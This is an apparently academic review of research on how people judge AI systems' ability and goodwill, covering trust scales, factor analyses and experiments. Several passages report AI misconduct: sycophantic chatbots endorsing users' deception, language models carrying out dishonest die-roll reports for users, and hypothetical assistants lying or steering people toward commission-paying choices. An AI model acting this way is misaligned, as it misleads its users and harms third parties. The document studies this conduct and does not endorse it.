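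The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. It can be applied to very simple devices. As Singh and Mayer note, one can say that a thermostat intends to warm the room. But a thermostat can do only one thing, so talk of intention adds nothing to a description of the switch. A planning system can reach its goal in ways that nobody has listed, so knowing the goal helps to predict what it will do in new circumstances. In this limited sense, planning weakens the claim that machines have no intentions and restores some of the predictive value that motives have in people.

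The *orthogonality thesis*, which Myers and Everett take from the work of Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, so intelligence does not guarantee goodwill. Armstrong illustrated this by asking how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that a more intelligent agent would be better at discovering moral truths and that anyone who recognises a moral reason has some motivation to act on it. Myers and Everett do not consider the matter settled, but nobody could safely rely on this second view when giving a machine control of a bank account.

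A planning system can therefore have goals that are bad for its user or for other people. If a travel assistant's only goal is to find the lowest fare, it may lie to the airline about a passenger's age. A user can predict this without deciding whether the assistant has feelings.

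## Questionnaires and surveys: whether people judge machines on two qualities

People who use machines may judge them as if they had goodwill, whatever philosophers conclude about whether they do. According to Myers and Everett, people want to know two things about an AI system, "Does it work?" and "Is it good?" To find out whether people judge these two qualities separately, researchers usually ask them to rate machines on a list of traits and then check which ratings correlate. The results can show how people think about machines, but not whether their judgments are correct.

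### How researchers build a trust scale

Kohn and colleagues describe trust as a latent variable, which means that researchers cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from something they can observe, such as answers to a questionnaire. Researchers collect words or statements related to trust, ask people how well each one fits a machine, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and average the answers that belong together.

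The qualities a survey finds depend partly on the words researchers include. In *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, the slides of a 2025 talk, Malle describes how he and Ullman revised their measure of trustworthiness, which had four dimensions in their earlier work. For a new study, they deliberately included words about benevolence and asked people to sort 41 words and phrases into as many groups as they liked, and then name the groups. Almost three quarters of the participants made four or more groups. Malle and Ullman found five clusters of words that people tended to put together, one of which contained "kind", "caring" and "looks out for others". People cannot group kindness words if the list has few of them, so a scale may lack a benevolence dimension only because its makers left those words out.

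To decide which answers to average, researchers often use *factor analysis*, a statistical method for finding sets of answers that rise and fall together from one respondent to the next. In its simplest form it treats each answer as

x = λF + e,

where x is the answer to one item, F is an underlying attitude called a factor, λ is the item's *loading*, or how closely the answer follows the factor, and e is everything else that affects the answer. If all the variables have the same spread, two items that follow the same factor should correlate at the product of their loadings. Items with loadings of .9 and .8 should correlate at .72.

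Suppose instead that the items follow two different factors. Their expected correlation is then .72 (.9 × .8) multiplied by the correlation between the factors. If the factors correlate at .75, the items should correlate at only .54, which researchers can distinguish from .72 in their data. If the factors correlate at .966, the items should correlate at .70, which is almost the same as .72, so there is little reason to keep two factors. Researchers can let the data suggest the number of factors (exploratory analysis) or test an arrangement they chose beforehand (confirmatory analysis).

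### Four scales and their items

Everett and colleagues list 12 scales for measuring trust in machines and classify only half of them as including items on both performance and morality. That half includes the most widely used scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They drew its 12 items from two clusters of words that they took to be opposite ends of a single dimension from trust to distrust. One item is about the system's reliability and another is about its integrity, but researchers average all 12 items into one score.

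McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested what changes that score. They had 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helps choose a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app, and varied whether the system performed well or badly. The systems that performed well scored 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher, a very large difference. With another 270 people, they replaced the medical app with one for booking flights and varied integrity instead, meaning whether the system operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. The difference was 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

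A researcher therefore cannot tell from a low score on this scale what is wrong. An assistant that forgets to pay the rent and one that pays it but takes secret commissions could both score 3 out of 7. McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version for studies that measure trust repeatedly. Everett and colleagues classify this version as having no moral items.

McGrath and colleagues found two factors in the 12 items, as Spain and co-authors had in 2008 and Perrig and co-authors in 2023. But these factors separate trust from distrust. "The system is deceptive" belongs to the distrust factor and "The system has integrity" to the trust factor, although both items concern morality. Two factors support the theory of two qualities only if the items divide as the theory predicts.

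Malle and Ullman built that division into their scale. In the version Everett and colleagues describe, people rate a machine on 16 words or short phrases. The performance half is split into reliability and capability, and the moral half into sincerity and ethicality. The newer version adds benevolence to the moral half. Researchers can use the scale to record that people find a chatbot skilled but insincere.

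The *system trustworthiness scale* has 15 items grouped under Lee and See's three categories: performance, process and purpose. Lee and See proposed purpose as the machine equivalent of goodwill, but Everett and colleagues point out that the purpose items concern whether developers designed the machine for a specific task, not whether its intentions are good. A criminal could give the highest possible score to his own program for stealing bank passwords, because it performs the task accurately, he programmed it for that task, and he understands how it works.

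Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, wrote 11 items about "smart technologies". Six form a *human-like trust* score, which covers whether the technologies are caring and honest. The other five form a *functionality trust* score, which covers whether the technologies work and are dependable.

| Scale | Scores it produces | An item on ability | An item on goodwill or integrity |
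|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and co-authors, 12 items | One | "The system is reliable" | "The system has integrity" |
| Malle and Ullman, 16 items | Two for performance, two for morality | "Skilled" | "Authentic" |
| System trustworthiness scale, 15 items | Performance, process, purpose | "The system performs the task accurately" | None |
| Choung and colleagues, 11 items | Functionality, human-like | "Smart technologies work well" | "Smart technologies care about our well-being" |

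The moral items in the table describe a machine's character more than its conduct. Researchers have to infer whether people expect a machine to do damage from whether they call it caring or authentic. A 40-item scale for robots comes closer to measuring harm avoidance, since respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will "protect people". But its short version, which researchers use for repeated measurements, mostly covers what the robot can do. Items about harm to people other than the user are also rare. Choung and colleagues, for example, include an item on whether smart technologies take advantage of their users, but none about taking advantage of anyone else.

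### From three factors to two

Choung and colleagues started from the three factors of the 1995 model and wrote items for benevolence, integrity and competence. In April 2021 they put the items to 640 Americans, whom they chose to match the population in gender, age and race. The exploratory analysis produced two factors. The three benevolence items and the three integrity items went together, with loadings from .60 to .92, and the competence items formed a factor of their own, with loadings from .76 to .92. (The article's text and its table name different statistical procedures, so the grouping is more certain than the exact figures.)

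The weakest human-like item is that smart technologies "keep their commitments and deliver on their promises". It loads .60 on the human-like factor and .29 on functionality. Some overlap is to be expected, since Mayer and colleagues counted reliability as a moral quality and Lee and See counted it as a technical one.

The two scores correlated at .75, so they shared a little over half of their variation (.75² = .56). A respondent who thought smart technologies worked well usually also thought they were honest and caring. Functionality averaged 3.64 out of 5, and human-like trust averaged 3.27.

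Five years later Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, used these items with 403 American adults. Each participant read a short description of a new chatbot and rated the chatbot before talking to it. Liu and colleagues compared a three-factor model with a two-factor one. The models fitted the answers almost equally well, scoring .957 and .955 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect.

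In the three-factor model, benevolence and integrity correlated at .966. Items typically loaded on their own factor at .81 for benevolence and .90 for integrity, so the two factors correlated more strongly with each other than with the answers they were supposed to explain. Liu and colleagues dropped the three-factor model. The two-factor model's error of approximation, which should be below about .08, was .106. It fell to .076 only after the researchers allowed for the similar wording of two benevolence items, one about caring for people's well-being and one about sincere concern for their problems.

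So these participants hardly distinguished a caring chatbot from an honest one, but the single paragraph they had read about it gave them no basis for the distinction. The correlation of .966 shows that people merge the two qualities when they know little about a machine. It may be lower when they know more, such as when they know that a system is kind to its users but unfair to others, like the bank's AI in Singh and Mayer's example that favours married applicants.

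Liu and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot was American and called DiscoveryAI, and the others that it was Chinese and called ZhengheAI. Human-like trust was lower for the Chinese chatbot by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26, p = .009). Functionality trust was practically identical (p = .976), and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about 20 to 1. This result supports the remaining division better than any correlation, because if people had only one overall impression of a chatbot, a label that lowered one score should have lowered the other as well.

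People's answers still partly reflect a single overall impression. Everett and colleagues cite work by Lalot and Bertram in which a chatbot's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity formed one factor of trustworthiness. This is compatible with two strongly correlated factors, just as arithmetic and reading scores can both reflect general schooling and still be worth reporting separately. Liu and colleagues compared two factors only with three, so their analysis does not show how much would be lost by using one.

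### What the factors describe

The participants in Liu and colleagues' study all rated the same chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was presented under two names, and none of them had talked to it yet. The differences in their answers therefore came from the label and their own ideas about AI, not from anything the chatbot did. Choung and colleagues' respondents rated "smart technologies" in general, a category so broad that two respondents may have had different products in mind.

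Factor analysis of survey answers shows which beliefs tend to go together. Answers about how kind and how powerful ghosts are might well form two factors, whether or not ghosts exist. To find out whether ability and harm avoidance are separate qualities of machines, researchers would have to measure both in many machines and see whether they vary independently. Similarly, although people merge honesty and care, an AI system that follows its rules will not necessarily look after its user.

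People can also rate a machine's morality without having decided what sort of mind it has. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities on mind and morality. They gave the AIs low to moderate scores for mental agency (roughly, the capacity to think and act) and very low scores for the capacity to feel, but rated their moral agency higher than their mental agency. Even if this is a mistake, as Ryan would say, it suggests that people do not base their judgments of a machine's morality on their judgments of its mind.

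### How much each quality counts

Even if people form two separate impressions of a machine, one may matter much more for trust. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies to estimate an effect more precisely than any one of them could. Everett and colleagues report that a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and co-authors found that performance was a key predictor of trust in robots. A 2023 meta-analysis by Kaplan and co-authors, which covered AI more widely, found that trust was influenced by both performance and the impression that a system follows rules benevolently. Performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI they examined, but it mattered relatively more for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots.

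Everett and colleagues give the direction of these results but no effect sizes, so the results as they present them support only a ranking. That ranking may also rank performance too high, because a meta-analysis can combine only what earlier researchers measured, and they note that research on trust in AI has not consistently separated performance from morality.

Claessens and Everett compared performance and morality in a single study of 20 AI systems, a 2026 preprint that Everett and colleagues summarise. Both qualities went with higher trust overall, but their relative importance varied by system. For example, performance was the stronger indicator of trust for Google Maps, and morality was the stronger one for autonomous killer drones. A person who trusts AI in general "for its ability" may therefore be thinking of maps and search engines.

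The small weight of morality for a map app does not necessarily mean that people wouldn't mind a malicious one. Researchers who compare the importance of two qualities often use an equation such as

T = a + bA + cH + e,

where T is trust, A is the rating for ability, H is the moral rating, and e is the part of trust that the ratings leave unexplained. To put the weights b and c on the same footing, they multiply each by the standard deviation of its rating and divide by that of trust. If nearly everyone considers Google Maps harmless, the moral ratings hardly vary, their standard deviation is close to zero, and so is the adjusted weight. The same users might delete the app at once if they learned that it sold their location to burglars. People disagree much more about whether an armed drone is moral, so their disagreement has more room to show up in their trust.

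Choung and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of trust predicted people's intention to use smart technologies, which allows a rough comparison for consumer products. Their estimates include the indirect effects of trust through how useful and attractive people found the technologies. A one standard deviation increase in human-like trust went with a .36 standard deviation increase in intention, compared with .42 for functionality trust. They saw no clear difference in the pattern of effects, though they describe the total effect of functionality trust as greater.

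These two figures come from separate models, however, and the two scores correlate at .75, so each figure includes some of what belongs to the other. The published correlations make it possible to put both scores into one equation. Functionality trust correlated with intention at .65 and human-like trust at .57. The weight of functionality, with human-like trust held constant, is then

(.65 − .57 × .75) / (1 − .75²) ≈ .51,

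and the corresponding weight of human-like trust is about .19. On this simple calculation, which ignores ease of use and usefulness, ability matters more than twice as much as perceived character for the intention to use a smart product. That fits the result for Google Maps better than the result for drones, as one would expect with products that most people regard as low in risk.

None of these figures shows that trust causes use. People who already like their voice assistant may decide afterwards that it is useful and honest. Choung and colleagues assumed that trust makes people see a technology as useful, but they acknowledge that another study found support for the reverse. The respondents also answered all the questions in one sitting, so general optimism or scepticism about technology could have raised or lowered all of a person's answers together.

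Character may matter more when people judge what society should allow. In *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, Hurst and Sintov describe four studies, with a total of 3,937 participants, on whether people see integrity in the vehicles themselves. They report that people who trust the vehicles as moral agents are more willing to support policies that favour the vehicles. Someone choosing a smart speaker can think mainly about the speaker, but voters have to consider what autonomous vehicles do to pedestrians and other drivers.

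People who explain their trust in their own words often mention neither quality. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) reports a study in which people read short pitches for fictitious AI systems, chose which they would trust more, and explained why. Their most common reasons were that the system was relevant to them and that it seemed useful. One man preferred a system because, he said, most people eat out every day. The pitches gave no details about the quality of the data or the algorithm, so respondents could only assume that the systems worked. Some respondents seem to have answered the easier question of which system they would like to exist.

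### Differences between people and between countries

If people judged machines just as they judge each other, those who tend to trust strangers should also tend to trust machines. McGrath and colleagues measured both tendencies. In their first study, the tendency to trust people had no significant correlation with trust in any of the three AI systems. In the second, it correlated only with trust in the virtual assistant, although among participants who read about honest systems it also correlated with trust in the flight-booking app. The tendency to trust machines was a more consistent predictor. The two tendencies overlap only partly. Everett and colleagues report a moderate correlation between them in England, of about .45, and smaller ones in Germany and Singapore.

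In large surveys, trust in AI varies with its use. Gillespie and co-authors published a global survey of 48,340 people in 2025. According to Everett and colleagues, almost half said they were willing to trust AI overall, and respondents were more willing to trust it in healthcare than in human resources or as a generative tool. The survey's size makes this ranking fairly secure, but the reason for it is less certain. People might trust medical AI more because they think it is accurate, believe hospitals mean well, or expect a doctor to check the result.

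Dong and co-authors surveyed 10,000 people in 20 countries to look for a reason for such differences. People feared AI more when the abilities they expected it to have were a poorer match for the requirements of an occupation. So people seem to judge AI by what the job requires. Caring for the elderly, for example, presumably requires kindness as well as skill, which would explain why people give moral qualities more weight for some systems than for others.

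Trust in AI also varies widely between countries. Everett and colleagues cite a review by Dang and Li of more than 500 studies from 62 countries, in which average trust on a scale from 0 to 100 ran from 47.39 in Spain to 79.80 in Malaysia. Some of this gap may come from the questionnaires, because people in some countries choose the ends of a scale more readily than people in others, and a translated item may mean something slightly different. Even if the gap is real, it is a difference in overall trust. Everett and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether people in some countries care more about performance and people in others more about morality.

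### What respondents mean by their answers

People asked to rate the statement "smart technologies care about our well-being" from 1 to 5 have no good way to say that a thermostat cannot care about anything. A 1 could mean that, or it could mean that smart technologies are ruthless. Some people may choose 3 because the question makes no sense to them. The average of 3.27 for human-like trust in Choung and colleagues' survey probably reflects some such answers, but nobody can tell how many.

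Malle reports that about 20 percent of people decline to judge robots on moral trustworthiness, and that they decline more often when the robot is simpler or looks simpler. The remaining 80 percent may include people who would never have thought of a robot as ethical or sincere if they had not seen those words in the questionnaire. This also matters for the factor analyses, because respondents who see six moral statements about a machine may form one vague opinion on the spot and use it to answer all six, which would make the answers correlate strongly.

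Open questions are a partial check, because respondents have to find their own words. In *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a study of ideas about trust among Africans, respondents briefly described what trust meant to them, in answer to a question that did not mention AI. Many combined words that suit a system, such as reliability, with moral words such as honesty, integrity and respect. One wrote of believing that someone is "good and honest and will not harm me", or that something is "safe and reliable". This respondent expected both people and things to do no harm, but mentioned goodness only for people. The respondent came close to the distinction between goodwill and harm avoidance without being given a theory. Respondents may still have borrowed some of their vocabulary, since they also used words that appeared elsewhere in the questionnaire.

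People's answers can also differ from what they do. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it, and other research in which people called AI untrustworthy but followed its moral advice. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and behavior. After rating the chatbot, participants debated either government surveillance or social media with it for three rounds, and it argued against their opinion. On average, they moved about 10 points toward its side on a 100-point scale. Participants who believed it was Chinese had rated it lower on honesty and care, but their opinions moved about as much as those of participants who believed it was American.

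## Experiments that change a machine's ability or apparent goodwill

People who call a machine capable and honest usually say they trust it, but a survey cannot show which of these beliefs, if either, produces the trust. Experimenters can test this by making a machine work worse, or seem kinder, and measuring whether trust changes. If they assign people to the versions at random, any difference in trust too large to be chance must come from the versions. Engineers ran experiments like these on factory automation long before people could chat with a machine.

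### Faulty pumps in a simulated dairy

The classic experiments are in Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Operators ran a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. A pump sent raw milk to a heater, and a valve then sorted it by temperature. Properly heated milk went to the output tank, milk that was too cool went round again, and burnt milk went to waste. Operators could set the pump's speed themselves or leave it to an automatic controller.

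Muir and Moray gave the pump two kinds of fault. It could deliver a different flow from the one requested, and the screen could show a different flow from the real one. Each fault could be absent, constant or variable, which made nine combinations. Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation to repeat the study in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). In that version, constant errors made the delivered or displayed flow 10 percent too high, and the variable error in the pump's flow was random, with a standard deviation of 2 percent of the requested rate.

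In the 1996 experiments, operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even a fault that did not affect the plant's performance. By Lee and See's standard of calibration, this looks like too little trust, although a harmless fault may predict later damage. Distrust spread from one function of a component to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Operators used the automation they trusted and monitored it less, so they were unlikely to notice if their trust was misplaced.

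Jieun Lee's replication had twelve participants, all male students, but used data from only nine because the other three let the plant run dry and crash. The nine participants' trust averaged 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when it had a variable error (p = .04). Errors in the pump's actual flow had no significant effect on average trust. The replication seemed to overturn the main finding, because ratings of the pump's "responsibility" accounted for 76 percent of the variation in trust, while ratings of its competence accounted for only 62 percent.

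Responsibility was a moral quality in Barber's theory, but the questionnaire measured it with two questions about ability: whether the pump performed the task it was designed for and whether it kept up the volume of milk in the system. The two ratings correlated at .79, and all 324 pairs came from the same nine people, so it is uncertain which is the stronger predictor. The studies disagree about which aspect of ability matters more. Neither could compare ability with harm avoidance, because the operators had nothing to fear from a pump that worked perfectly.

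### Chatbots that vary in competence and warmth

Experimenters can vary a language model's skill and manner independently by changing its instructions. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal competence (capability and coherence) and minimal, medium or maximal warmth (friendliness). Fifty-eight participants, most of them around 20 years old, talked to all nine versions and rated each one on 7-point scales. Each participant discussed one topic: biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

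Trust in the chatbot rose by 2.31 points between minimal and maximal competence, but by only 0.60 points between minimal and maximal warmth. Kadambi and colleagues report the competence effect as 0.72 standard deviations, and the same formula gives about 0.19 for warmth. Most of the gain from competence came between the minimal and medium levels, and raising warmth from medium to maximal had no detectable effect on trust. Warmth had a large effect on how human the chatbot seemed, raising that rating by 1.31 points, whereas competence had no significant effect on it.

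Warmth also added about as much trust to an incompetent chatbot as to a competent one (interaction p = .90). The ratings fit a simple rule in which people add up separate amounts of trust for each quality. Mayer and colleagues thought that a lack of any one factor might undermine trust altogether, in which case warmth should have added less trust to a chatbot that could not answer the question.

The ratio of almost four to one between the effects depends on how strong the instructions were, and no common unit can show that "minimal competence" is as large a change as "minimal warmth". A chatbot instructed to be incompetent gives visibly bad answers, while one instructed to be cold may still give good answers in a flat tone. Participants also had little to lose from a curt reply about biology. Friendliness is only a rough stand-in for harm avoidance, because a friendly assistant can still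 recommend the hotel that pays its developer.

Another 57 participants talked to versions that varied in empathy. Cognitive empathy, which means working out what someone else thinks or feels, raised trust by about half a point. Affective empathy, which means sharing the feeling, had no detectable effect. This is consistent with the result for competence, since understanding a person's situation is partly a skill.

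*When the bot walks the talk* (Lalot and Bertram, 2024) tested the 1995 model on chatbots, from perceived trustworthiness through to people's intention to use the chatbot. It compared an impersonal chatbot with one that addressed the user by name and referred to earlier conversations. According to the University of Basel's summary, *Conversing with chatbots what influences trust*, participants considered the personal chatbot more competent and more benevolent, and were more willing to use it. But they did not see significantly more integrity in it, and did not trust it much more overall. Competence and integrity mattered more to their trust than benevolence did.

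Using someone's name may suggest care, but it gives no evidence of honesty. This is a reason not to merge integrity with benevolence, even though people's answers about the two often go together. Lalot also says, in the University of Basel summary, that she can imagine someone feeling betrayed if a chatbot's advice turned out badly. Anyone who did feel betrayed would be treating the chatbot as something they had trusted in Ryan's strict sense, even if he is right that it cannot deserve such trust.

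An experiment covered in PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* varied something closer to harm avoidance. A chatbot responded to a moral dilemma either by accepting harm to some people to achieve a better result or by refusing to cause any harm. The researchers also varied the chatbot's conversational style and the severity of the dilemma, and they measured trustworthiness as competence, benevolence and integrity. They found no single conversational cue that guaranteed trust.

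### How far signs of capability reach

Most people see an assistant's screen before they know how well it works. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested whether a more capable-looking screen changes all three judgments in the 1995 model. In July 2026, 270 American Reddit users installed a browser extension and read a discussion about COVID-19 vaccines with a panel marked "AI Assistant" beside it. For some participants the assistant only summarised the post, and for others it also assigned topics and checked facts. Half of each group saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

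People who saw three functions recognised that the assistant could do more (a standardised effect of .40). No other effect of either change remained significant after Mao and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The table gives the effects on the three trust judgments, where q is the corrected p-value.

| Judgment of the assistant | Effect of showing three functions | Effect of showing an explanation |
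|---|---|---|
| Ability | .11 (q = .22) | .03 (q = .79) |
| Integrity | .09 (q = .27) | .10 (q = .26) |
| Benevolence | .04 (q = .79) | .15 (q = .12) |

The researchers chose a sample size that could detect medium effects, so the study may have missed small ones. Extra functions may have slightly raised perceived ability, and explanations may have slightly raised perceived benevolence, but the results in the table make large effects of either unlikely. Listing more functions seems to be a poor way to win trust, at least from someone who has only just met the assistant.

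Participants' impressions were much more closely related to each other than to the features of the screen. People who considered the assistant more intelligent tended to rate it higher on ability (.65), integrity (.49) and benevolence (.36). Among people who thought it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more humanlike rated it higher on benevolence (.34) but not significantly higher on integrity or ability. Mao and colleagues stress that these are associations among answers given at the same time.

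Participants also distinguished integrity from benevolence better than Liu and colleagues' participants, who had only read a paragraph about a chatbot. In this study, ability and integrity were the most closely related pair, with an estimated overlap of .68. Seeing an assistant at work may have helped, though the two studies also asked different questions.

Perceived intelligence correlated with perceived integrity and benevolence, even though nothing on the screen gave evidence of those two traits. If people infer good character from intelligence, a developer could improve a machine's moral reputation just by making it smarter.

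### Inferring morality from intelligence

Myers and Everett tested this inference in nine preregistered experiments with almost 4,000 participants. In one of the main experiments, 695 people in the UK read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Each participant read that Tom or OmegaAI was extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality, and was told to assume that this was correct. Participants then rated the other quality, along with trustworthiness and danger, from 1 to 7.

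Participants expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral. The difference in intelligence explained about 11 percent of the variation in morality ratings that other factors in the analysis did not explain. Participants also expected the more moral agent to be more intelligent, and the difference in morality explained about 15 percent of the corresponding variation in intelligence ratings.

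These differences could reflect a belief that intelligent agents tend to be moral, rather than a belief that intelligence makes them moral. In another experiment, 739 people therefore rated an agent before and after its intelligence rose from very low to superhuman. Tom's intelligence rose because he took a pill, and OmegaAI's because of a breakthrough in machine learning. Tom's morality rating rose by only about 0.2 points, while OmegaAI's rose by about 1.1.

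Myers and Everett separated *moral competence*, which is understanding, predicting and explaining right and wrong, from *moral motivation*, which is wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They did so because a more intelligent agent could reasonably be expected to know more about morality, and might better predict that an action will hurt someone, without being more motivated to avoid harm. A con artist, for example, also needs to understand what people consider wrong. Myers and Everett also told participants to treat intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those goals are.

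Even with that definition, participants expected the more intelligent agent to have better motives. The table gives the changes, in standard deviations, from an experiment with 362 people.

| Rating | Change for OmegaAI | Change for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | +1.07 | +0.56 |
| Trustworthiness | +1.05 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Danger | −0.17 | +0.29 |

Greater intelligence made people trust the AI much more but had no clear effect on their trust in the man. Myers and Everett suggest that people can easily imagine a clever, cruel person but find it less natural to imagine a cruel AI. If so, experience with other people keeps us from trusting someone just because they are clever, but we still make that mistake with machines.

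The results for danger are less consistent. The small drop for OmegaAI in the table is weak evidence, and in other experiments in the series more intelligence made AI seem more dangerous. In the last experiment, 365 people said directly how they expected the rise in intelligence to change the agent. They expected an AI to become both more trustworthy (0.78 standard deviations) and more dangerous (0.46). These ratings are compatible if people think the AI probably means well but could do more damage if it doesn't. Participants who expected a greater increase in moral motivation also expected a greater increase in trustworthiness and a smaller increase in danger. Moral competence had no such benefit after controlling for motivation.

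The scenarios may have encouraged the inference. The first of these experiments asked participants what they expected of the agent "given" its high intelligence, which suggests that intelligence should affect their answer. The before-and-after experiments also started from very low intelligence. An AI that understands almost nothing can hardly be concerned about harm, so some of the increase may reflect the AI gaining basic understanding, not a belief that the most intelligent machines are the kindest. OmegaAI was also imaginary, so participants had no conduct to judge. People who had seen an intelligent assistant lie might trust its motives less.

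### How evidence of one quality passes for evidence of the other

The inference would be harmless if intelligence and harm avoidance did go together in machines to the degree that people expect. Suppose that both are on scales where the average machine scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A user sees that a machine's ability is a and believes that the two qualities correlate at r. With a simple linear relationship, the user will expect harm avoidance of ra. If the true correlation is ρ, the best estimate is ρa, and the user's error is

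(r − ρ)a.

The error grows with ability, a. If the user assumes a correlation of .5 and the true one is .1, a machine two standard deviations above average in ability will seem one standard deviation above average in harm avoidance, when the evidence supports only 0.2. The user will not make this error about a machine of average ability. This overtrust is greatest for the most capable machines, which can also do the most damage.

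A family makes this mistake if it lets its bill-paying assistant choose an investment fund because the assistant has "never let them down". Paying bills reliably is little evidence of whether the assistant would favour a fund that pays a commission, but the family may stop looking for evidence because they think they already have it.

Myers and Everett concede that people who treat intelligence as a sign of good conduct may often be roughly right about current AI systems, because more capable systems tend to agree more closely with human moral judgments. They attribute this largely to developers' safety training. If so, these people will be right only as long as developers keep doing that training, and they would misjudge a capable model released without it or retrained to remove its effects.

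They also argue that this kind of training makes a system behave as if it cared, which is less than the motive participants attributed to it. Someone who believes the system has that motive may expect too much of it in situations the training did not cover.

### Flattery as evidence of goodwill

People can make the opposite error, accepting a machine's advice because its manner is pleasant. *Sycophancy* in a chatbot means flattery and undue agreement with the user. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic. The warmth in the study by Kadambi and colleagues was mostly a matter of tone, and a chatbot with a warm tone can still tell users they are wrong. Sycophancy changes the content of an answer, so the chatbot tells users they are right even when they are wrong.

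*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people on interpersonal conflict. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

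Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Random assignment should have spread any participants who really were in the right evenly between the groups, so their presence cannot explain why one group ended up more certain. For those participants, though, agreement was good advice. The experiments measured participants' intentions shortly after they got the advice, so whether they later lost friends over it is unknown.

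In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found something similar with political opinions. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made participants' opinions more extreme and made them more certain they were right. Participants also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. They seem to have treated agreement as a sign of fairness, so their ratings of a chatbot's integrity partly measured how much it agreed with them.

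Rathje and colleagues found that participants enjoyed the conversations because the chatbot validated them, but that their opinions hardened because it presented one-sided facts. A user who learns to discount compliments would therefore still be vulnerable to the one-sided facts. The finding also suggests that a developer could keep the validation and balance the facts without losing much of what users like.

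In both sets of experiments, people could judge how an answer made them feel much more easily than what it left out. Someone who asks whether to apologise to a sister will notice at once that the chatbot is supportive. To notice that the advice is bad, they would need to know how the sister sees the quarrel, which the chatbot failed to ask about. The bad advice also harms the sister, although she never used the chatbot and the trust ratings don't include her judgment of it.

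### Machines that favour their users

When a machine's user and other people have opposing interests, avoiding harm to one may require harming the other. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) studied an extreme case in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In six online surveys, they asked 1,928 Americans about self-driving cars that can save several pedestrians only by sacrificing a passenger. In one survey, 76 percent said it would be more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants approved of such cars and wanted other people to buy them, but for themselves they preferred cars that protect their passengers at all costs.

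Participants therefore knew which car was more moral and still did not want to ride in it, which is consistent with the matching bias Everett and colleagues describe. Their reluctance also makes sense if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, because a passenger in the more moral car is more vulnerable. However, such dilemmas are very rare on real roads, and buyers would seldom know how a car would resolve one.

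Dishonesty is a more common way for a machine to serve its user at others' expense. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used a task in which people report die rolls and earn more for higher numbers. When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. Others had a machine report for them. Among those who could only set the machine's goal, by choosing how to balance accuracy against profit, more than 84 percent cheated to some extent. Participants who had to write explicit rules for the machine cheated much less.

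The goal setting let people ask for money without asking for a lie. In another part of the research, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or a human agent. The models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this obedience but usually did not eliminate it. Such a model is able and does what the user wants, but whoever pays out the money would judge it less favorably.

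These experiments measured what people delegated, not whom they trusted. They show that users will accept the proceeds when a machine does wrong on their behalf without their explicitly telling it to. A company that asks only its users whether its assistant is trustworthy may therefore get a good score because of the harm the assistant does to others. The experiments do not show that people prefer dishonest machines, since many participants might have been just as satisfied with an honest one if it had paid the same.

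### Changing the impression without changing the machine

In several of these experiments, trust changed although the machine did not. Kadambi and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 for all of their chatbots. The assistant on the Reddit page was a set of texts that Mao and colleagues had prepared in advance, and OmegaAI never existed. Such experiments can explain perceived trustworthiness, but they provide no evidence about actual trustworthiness. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues more generally that using "trust" for both the psychological process and whether a system deserves it hides the difference between them.

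Some of the manipulations changed how well the machine performed. These allow a version of Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, in which researchers alter a system and see whether trust changes too. People judged ability fairly well. Operators noticed faulty pumps, and students trusted a chatbot far less when it gave incoherent answers. The extra trust that came from a friendly tone is harder to justify, since tone does not make an answer about biology more accurate.

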